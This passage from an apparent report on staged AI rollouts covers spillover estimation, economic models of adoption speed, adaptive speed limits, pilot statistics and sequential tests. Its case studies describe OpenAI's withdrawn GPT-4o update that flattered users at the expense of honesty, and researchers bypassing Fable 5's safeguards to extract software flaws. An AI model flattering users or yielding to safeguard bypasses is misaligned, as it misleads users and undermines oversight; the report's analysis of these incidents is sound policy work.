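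Overman and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated dating site with 200 users, half representing people and half bots, all played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The treatment put a story about a happy couple in a user's feed, and the outcome was how many of the four discussions in the feed the user liked or answered. Treating everyone raised this number by 0.505 for the simulated people and lowered it by 0.418 for the bots. The average effect across all users was only 0.043, and the standard estimates were close to zero. With a fairly accurate bot detector, the new method's estimates of the effect on people were off by 0.037 on average.

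The simulation shows that a large effect on people can disappear in an average, but not how often this happens. It included no real people, and the simulated people and bots reacted in opposite ways because their instructions made the people optimistic and the bots cynical. The best bot detector gave the worst estimate in the final round, off by 0.159, compared with about 0.06 for the two weaker ones. Overman and colleagues attribute this to less variation between the sets of accounts. The detectors were designed to get the overall share of humans right. A real detector that mistook many older users for bots could hide harm to those users.

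### When access depends on age, country or vetting

The methods so far require choosing at random who gets access first. Most of the rollouts described earlier use a rule instead, such as a minimum age, a list of countries or a vetting procedure. Such rules can break two conditions that *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines. *Exchangeability* means that people with and without access would have the same outcomes on average if their access were the same. *Positivity* means that everyone had some chance of getting access and some chance of not getting it.

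Suppose the developer opens the writing assistant to all adults, who make up 80% of a city, and bars minors. Without any AI, 2 in every 1,000 adults and 4 in every 1,000 minors lose money. Access adds 3 victims per 1,000 adults, and the spillover adds 3.2 per 1,000 in both groups. After the release, adults therefore have 2 + 3 + 3.2 = 8.2 victims per 1,000 and minors have 4 + 3.2 = 7.2. The difference of 1 matches neither effect. Adjusting for age can't fix this, because all adults have access and no minors do. For the same reason, the data can't show what access would do to a 12-year-old.

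The developer can still measure how adults' access affects minors, which is the effect it needs to know if it plans to keep minors out. Even with a rule about who may have access, it can randomize when and where those people get it. For example, it could open the assistant to adults in randomly chosen cities first. The difference in outcomes between minors in the early and late cities is then the indirect effect of adults' use, and no minor needs an account. Similarly, a developer with a long queue of approved security teams could draw lots to decide which teams start first.

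Other comparisons are possible without any randomisation, though each has its own biases.

| Comparison | What it can estimate | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| People just above and just below an age limit | Direct effect near that age | Both get the spillover; some lie about their age; other rights start at the same birthday |
| Countries with and without access, before and after the release | Overall effect in a country | Effects cross borders; the countries may already have different trends; some people evade the rule |
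| Approved applicants and applicants still waiting | Direct effect on applicants | Stronger applicants may get approval sooner; those waiting also get the spillover |
| Non-users in places with heavy and light use | Indirect effect | The places differ in income, age and how often victims report |
| The same non-users before and after a stage | Indirect effect | Anything else that changes over time |

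Spillovers often bias comparisons between groups in a predictable direction. Suppose a release raises scam losses from 2 to 9 per 1,000 in one country, and scammers there also raise losses from 2 to 3 per 1,000 in the country next door. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives 6 instead of the actual increase of 7, so the comparison makes the release look safer than it is.

The same kind of bias makes a programme for defenders look less useful than it is. Suppose approved organisations suffer 5 break-ins a year instead of 10, and the flaws they repair in shared software reduce break-ins at the organisations still waiting from 10 to 7. The two groups then differ by only 2 break-ins a year, although the programme prevented 5 at the approved organisations and 3 at those still waiting. A developer that judged the programme by this difference might end it because the benefit to the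 waiting organisations made the difference smaller.

### Data on people who don't use the system

Estimating any indirect effect requires data on outcomes for people who have no account with the developer. Banks, the police, hospitals and schools record some of these outcomes. For the scams, a bank could supply monthly counts of victims by city and age group, and the developer could supply the share of each group with access, without either sharing names. The number of people in each group is also needed, since 50 victims among 10,000 teenagers is a rate ten times as high as 50 among 100,000.

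Counts alone don't show how people were exposed. Researchers can ask a sample of non-users whether their friends or colleagues use the system. They should also ask which other AI tools the non-users use, because some may have a substitute, which would make them poor examples of life without AI. Researchers who sample toddlers' feeds instead should do so before and after each stage.

Changes in reporting can distort the estimate as much as missing data. Suppose half of all scam victims report their loss when access is at 10%, and publicity about AI scams raises this to 60% by the time access reaches 30%. Reports from non-users then rise from 1.2 to 1.92 per 1,000. A developer that assumed half of victims reported throughout would infer a rise from 2.4 to 3.84 victims per 1,000 and put the spillover at 7.2, when it is 4. Asking a random sample of people whether they have lost money, whether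 or not they reported it, would avoid this error. The first survey has to take place before the first stage, because the rate without access can't be measured once access has begun to spread.

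## How fast should access widen, and what should permit the next stage?

Delaying the next stage is worthwhile only if the developer learns something in the meantime or somebody uses the time to reduce the harm. Learning can come *by use*, when people discover what a system does because others are using it, or *by waiting*, as when a side effect appears after a year or a researcher finishes a study of an older system.

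Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe. Full release brings a benefit of 1 a year if it is safe and a harm of 3 a year if it isn't. The developer chooses how much access to give in the first year, then chooses again for the second year based on whatever it has learned. Giving access to 10% of people is enough to reveal whether the system is safe. The table shows the expected total over both years.

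| Access in the first year | Learning by waiting, release is permanent | Learning by use, release is permanent | Learning by use, access can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 10% of people | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On average, a year of full release is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. A developer that waits and learns whether the system is safe earns nothing in the first year, but releasing it afterwards only if it is safe is worth 0.8. If the developer can learn this only from people using the system, it learns nothing by waiting, and a small release is best. If it can also withdraw access, it does best by releasing the system to everyone at once.

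Economists who disagree about how fast society should adopt AI mostly differ in their assumptions about these two things. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about the risks as time passes. In the model, the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, so it starts slowly and speeds up. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical growth calls for slower adoption. The example gives a sense of why. If everything at stake doubles in the second year, the total from an immediate, permanent release rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while the total from waiting rises from 0.8 to 1.6.

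In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) instead assumes that regulators learn from real use. This generally favours faster adoption, because society then discovers harms sooner and can react. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists some harms that are hard to assess without deployment, such as the costs of misinformation and the disruption of education.

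This is a good argument for starting, but a weaker one for opening a system to everyone. In the table, 10% access yields as much information as full access, and full release comes out ahead in the last column only because of its first-year benefits. Use also yields only the information that somebody records, and toddlers' feeds are easy to overlook.

Withdrawing access rarely ends all the harm, either. Suppose a share q of the yearly harm continues afterward, because people have become dependent on the system or the things they made with it still circulate. Full release is then worth 1.00 − 0.6q and the 10% release is worth 0.82 − 0.06q, so full release is better only if q is below a third.

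### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning at once in *Technology Speed Limits*. At each date, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the gain or loss grows with scale. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager to expand, because it bears only part of the harm or collects an outsized share of the gains.

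The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how eager it is, so she looks for the policy with the best worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an *adaptive speed limit* is such a policy. It caps scale at each date and imposes no tax or penalty below the cap. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far she would scale the technology herself, given the evidence she has. The cap rises when the evidence is reassuring and stays where it is when the evidence is worrying.

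The proof has two steps. First, no policy can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator would get by running the technology herself, because the firm may know nothing that she doesn't. Second, the speed limit never does worse than that. If the firm goes all the way to the cap, the outcome is exactly what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short, it must have private reasons for caution, and because the firm is more eager than society, a risk that deters the firm would deter society too. For example, if the cap is 30% and internal incident reports persuade the firm to stay at 10%, society is better off at 10% than at 30%.

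Other policies offer the same guarantee. For example, the regulator could promise the firm a payment for reaching the cap. But she would later want to cancel the payment, because it might tempt a firm with bad private news to expand anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there are finitely many possible levels of scale, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace with a better one. This matters because a firm that expects a rule to change may alter its behaviour to influence the new rule.

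The result also holds if people can reduce the harm over time, for instance through safety research or new laws. The regulator then sets the cap by accounting for the chance that a bad technology becomes good, which falls as the technology's scale grows.

The guarantee is about the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. It also depends on a regulator who represents society. A developer that sets its own speed limit will probably set it too high, for the same reason it needed a limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

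### One limit for each group

Their model has a single scale, while a staged rollout has an access limit for each user group. If harms add up, as in the exposure matrix with fixed entries, the harm from group A's access doesn't depend on group B's limit, so having separate limits makes little difference to the harm side of the calculation. But a ceiling on the risk to one group makes the limits depend on each other. In the two-group example, the exposure of each member of B, which was $0.4\,x_A + x_B$, had to stay at or below 0.6. If A's limit is 0.5, B's can be at most 0.4. If A has full access, B's can be at most 0.2. Whichever group goes first therefore leaves less of the allowed risk for the other.

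With several groups, the argument that society should welcome a firm's restraint can also fail. Suppose the caps allow security teams full access from January and the public from July. A firm might decide that security teams aren't profitable, give them no early access, and open the system to everyone in July. This stays within every cap, but society loses the benefit of giving defenders a head start. The regulator would need a further condition, such as a ban on public access until defenders have had the system for some months. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems don't cover rules of that kind.

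*Regulating Transformative Technologies* offers some support for separate limits for different user groups. It finds that applying the same rule to every sector helps, but generally can't produce the best adoption path. The finding concerns industries, but user groups that differ in vulnerability pose a similar problem.

Hosting the system lets a developer relax the other main assumption, that expansion is permanent. The developer can then lower a cap as well as raise it, which makes starting high less risky. But harm is harder to undo in some groups than in others. The developer can close a teenager's account immediately, but it can't recall a humiliating video that the teenager has already sent round the school. A group whose use does lasting harm should start with a lower cap than one whose use does harm that stops when access stops.

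### Testing, approval and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint, studies when a regulator should require a test on a limited number of users. In its model, the regulator should do so when the expected harm of full release exceeds the benefit but the developer can still withdraw the system. For example, if the harm in the earlier example rises from 3 to 5, a year of full release is worth −0.2. With learning from use and the option to withdraw, releasing to everyone is worth 0.60 over two years, testing on 10% of users is worth 0.78, and doing nothing is worth 0.

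Guerreiro and colleagues also derive the best size for the test. Let n be the number of testers and κ the number that would make learning certain, and let the chance of learning be $(n/\kappa)^\alpha$, with α between 0 and 1. If N people could eventually use the system, the best number of testers, up to a maximum of κ, is

$$n = \kappa\left(\frac{\alpha \Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

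Here Λ is the expected later gain per person from the information, divided by the present loss from adding one more tester. With a million potential users, κ = 10,000, α = ½ and Λ = 0.01, the best test has 2,500 people and a 50% chance of revealing the harm. A developer that estimates the loss per tester at half that amount doubles Λ and chooses 10,000 testers. Developers who are too optimistic, or who ignore harm to others, underestimate this loss and so test on too many people.

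Making developers pay for the harm would solve the problem if they agreed with society about the risks. But suppose a release is worth $10 million to the developer, and society expects $16 million of harm while the developer expects $4 million. Even if it must pay for all the harm, the developer expects to gain $6 million, so it releases the system. A tax on expected harm could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers have a reason to misreport it. Liability is weaker still when the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

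In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the best policy is a mandatory test, after which the regulator approves or withdraws the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. This result follows partly from their choice to judge outcomes by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. They accept that liability works well when developers know more than regulators and the two broadly agree.

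They also assume that the regulator can only permit or forbid an irreversible release. That seems too strict for a small pilot. In the example with a harm of 5, a permanent release to 10% of people is still worth 0.68, because it leaves the decision about the other 90% open. This doesn't apply to published weights, because nobody can limit them to 10% of people.

### What a clean pilot rules out

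The economic models describe learning in the abstract, but a developer needs an *expansion rule*, a condition fixed in advance that must be met before access widens to the next stage. The simplest rule is that nobody was harmed in the pilot, which is stronger evidence of safety when more people took part.

If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

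$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If there are no cases in a pilot of 10,000 users, the upper 95% bound on the rate is 3 in 10,000, or 1 in 3,333. If 200 of those users belong to a vulnerable group, the bound for that group is 3/200, or 1.5%.

Suppose the developer then releases the system to 10 million people, of whom 2% are vulnerable, as in the pilot. The overall bound allows up to 3,000 cases that the pilot could have missed. The bound for the 200,000 vulnerable people allows the same number, so all 3,000 could be in the vulnerable group. Lowering that group's bound to 0.6%, the ceiling used earlier, would require 500 vulnerable people in the pilot, which would expose more of them to a risk that nobody has measured yet.

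The bound also assumes that the developer notices every case. If it hears about only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. And it assumes that the pilot's users resemble later ones, which is unlikely if they are enthusiasts who volunteered. For harms that also happen without the system, such as scams, a pilot will record cases even if the system causes none, so the developer has to compare people with and without access.

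### Checking every day

A developer comparing the two groups will want to check the results daily, since waiting until the end of a stage could leave people exposed to a harm that was obvious in the first week. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With a standard test at the 5% level, checking the accumulating data ten times at even intervals produces a false alarm about 19% of the time.

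*Sequential tests* let a team check the results repeatedly while limiting the chance of a false alarm. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes one that Uber used for changes to its app. At each check, the software compares how probable the data are under a range of possible differences between users with and without the change with how probable they are if there is no difference. It raises an alert when the ratio of these probabilities reaches a threshold, such as 20. If the change has no effect, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many checks are made.

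In Uber's example, a new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users, moving up one stage each day, and engineers or the system can switch it off after an alert. Zhao and colleagues compared this fixed schedule with two that adapt. One picks the number of users needed to detect a change of a given size. The other widens access as far as it can while keeping the probability of exceeding a set loss below a limit such as 10%.

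The limit on risk is the most useful idea for AI. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 10% chance of more than 30 extra victims in the next stage. If the data so far leave a 10% chance that the harm exceeds 2.3 extra victims per 1,000 users, the stage can include about 13,000 people. If more data lower that figure to 1.4, the stage can include about 21,000. The developer can therefore widen access as uncertainty about the harm shrinks.

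Zhao and colleagues tested the schedules on records from a real rollout, adding an artificial change of about 5% to the treated users' results. Every schedule detected the change in at least 97% of 200 runs, taking 44 to 58 hours on average. The risk-based schedule was the quickest, but it exceeded the permitted loss in 12% of runs rather than the intended 10%.

Those results concern a measure that was positive in 70% of sessions, and serious harms are much rarer. By Zhao and colleagues' approximate formula, detecting a 5% change in such a measure takes about 2,600 observations in each group on average. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 230,000. They warn that a feature may have flaws even if there is no alert, because the sample may be too small.

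### Harms that a clean pilot misses

Some harms take longer to appear than the pilot lasts. Suppose cases take six months to appear on average, at a constant rate, and the pilot lasts two months. Only about 28% of the harm will have appeared by the end, so a pilot of 10,000 users with no cases can't rule out a rate as high as about 1 case in 950 users, compared with 1 in 3,333 if all the harm had appeared. In simulations of rubella vaccination, an extreme example, the harm took around 15 years to rise. Adding users to a short pilot helps only by catching more of the early cases. If no case appears in the first two months, only a longer pilot can reveal the harm, and the developer can run it with a small number of users.

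A pilot also can't detect harm in a group it leaves out. An adults-only trial has no minors with access, so n is 0 and the bound is infinite. Almost every pilot also leaves out people without accounts. Zhao and colleagues warn about the same problem on a smaller scale, when a company tests a feature in a couple of cities and then releases it in every city.

Finally, a harm may sustain itself only once several groups have access. In the earlier example of hijacked accounts, cases died out within either group alone but grew by 20% a generation when the groups were connected. If hijacking spreads only between people who have the system, cases would die out in separate pilots with each group, then grow once the developer opened the system to both.

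Outbreaks may get larger before access is wide enough for them to continue indefinitely, which would give the developer some warning. If both groups have the same share of access, and each case can spread only to people with access, the reproduction number is roughly 1.2 times that share, or 0.6 at 50% access and 0.96 at 80%. A single new case then leads to about 2.5 cases in total at 50%, counting itself, and about 25 at 80%. A developer would see this growth if it tracked how many cases each outbreak produced, but not if it tracked only whether each outbreak had ended.

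### GPT-4o: a test that measured the wrong thing

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed a pilot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model did well on most of the company's own evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty), and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

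The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

A larger pilot would only have made the misleading result more precise, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately but may have caused the problem together. A rollout can go wrong in the same way when it combines user groups that caused no problems separately.

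OpenAI responded by making behaviour problems, such as deception, a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and user tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. These changes are sensible, but they address the decision to launch and don't set a minimum time at partial access. This rollout went from its start to all users in two days.

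### Fable 5: a halt without a rule

In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 although nobody had reported any harm from it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours before launch trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly.

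The government ordered that foreign nationals be cut off after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this result revealed no special danger, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

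Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so everybody lost access because of an order about one group. A developer can apply a limit to a particular group only if it can tell who belongs to that group, and it should test whether it can do this before an emergency.

There was also no published condition for halting or resuming the release. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that recalling models over a single narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if applied across the industry. RUSI contrasts the American approach, in which a classified threshold determines which models the government may preview, with the EU's published legal powers to request access. The uncertainty also affected OpenAI, which the US government asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions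 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Developers and governments could use a scale like that to decide when to reverse a stage of the rollout, if they agreed in advance on the score that would trigger a reversal.

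### A worked expansion rule

The writing assistant from the scam example illustrates a fuller rule. The developer has opened it to 10% of residents in some randomly chosen cities and to nobody in the others, and wants to expand access to 30%. Banks supply monthly counts of scam victims, including victims who don't use the assistant. The developer published the conditions below before the first stage. All the numbers are invented.

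| What the developer measures | Access may widen if | Access goes back one stage if |
|---|---|---|
| Extra victims among non-users | The upper 95% bound, projected to the next stage, is at most 1 per 1,000 a month | A sequential test shows more than 1 per 1,000 |
| Extra victims among users | The same bound is at most 5 per 1,000 a month | A sequential test shows more than 5 per 1,000 |
| Users over 75 who lose their savings after the assistant calls a scam message genuine | The upper 95% bound is at most 0.6% | There are 3 cases among the first 500 |
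| Time since the last user of the stage joined | At least 90 days have passed | No waiting time applies |

The 90 days allow two months for a scam to empty an account and one more for the bank's figures to arrive. The ceiling is lower for non-users because they didn't choose the risk and get nothing in return.

After 90 days, there are 2.4 victims a month per 1,000 non-users in the cities with access and 2.0 in the others. The extra harm is 0.4, with an upper bound of 0.5. Getting a bound that tight takes three months of records on about 400,000 non-users in each set of cities, and more records if people in the same city have similar risks. If the spillover grows in proportion to access, widening access to 30% could cause as many as 1.5 extra victims a month per 1,000 non-users, which is over the ceiling. The next stage is therefore 20%, which could cause at most 1.0.

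A rule based only on harm to users would have allowed access to widen to 30%. There are 3.4 extra victims per 1,000 users at the first stage, and there would be about 4.2 at 30%, which is below the users' ceiling of 5. At 30%, there would also be 1.2 extra victims per 1,000 non-users.

At 20% access, the extra harm to non-users is 0.8, with an upper bound of about 0.9. The rule now permits a share of at most about 22%, so the rollout has almost no room to expand. Waiting longer won't raise that limit, but reducing the harm could. If banks halved the spillover by delaying suspicious payments, the upper bound at 20% would fall to about 0.5, and the developer could widen access to 40%.

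These projections assume that effects grow linearly with access. The developer can make that assumption safer by at most doubling access at each stage, though a threshold could still lie just beyond the current one. When a new group joins, such as businesses, its access should be treated as a new stage and start small, in some cities where residents already have access and some where they don't. Otherwise, nobody will know whether later effects came from both groups having access.

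The developer needs to observe at least 500 users over 75 without a case to bring the upper bound on the rate down to 0.6%. One case wouldn't end the rollout, but it would raise the number needed to about 790. Three cases among 500 would trigger a reversal because the observed rate would equal the 0.6% ceiling. If the true rate were only 0.2%, this would still happen by chance about 8% of the time. The developer could avoid such false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before reversing, but more people would lose their savings while it waited.

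The rule also has to work when something goes wrong. The developer should rehearse reversing an expansion, including for one group at a time, and give the decision to somebody who doesn't depend on the product's sales. It should pause expansion if a tester raises a serious objection, even when every number looks good, or if there is a break in the banks' data. Going back one stage is usually better than closing the system, because people who suddenly lose all access may move to a worse substitute. After a repair, the 90 days start again.

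Reducing access also provides evidence. If access goes from 20% back to 10%, the extra losses among non-users should fall from 0.8 per 1,000 to 0.4. If they stay at 0.8, the scammers have probably found another tool or kept what they learned from this one. The developer then knows that withdrawing access may not reverse the harm, and should make later stages smaller.
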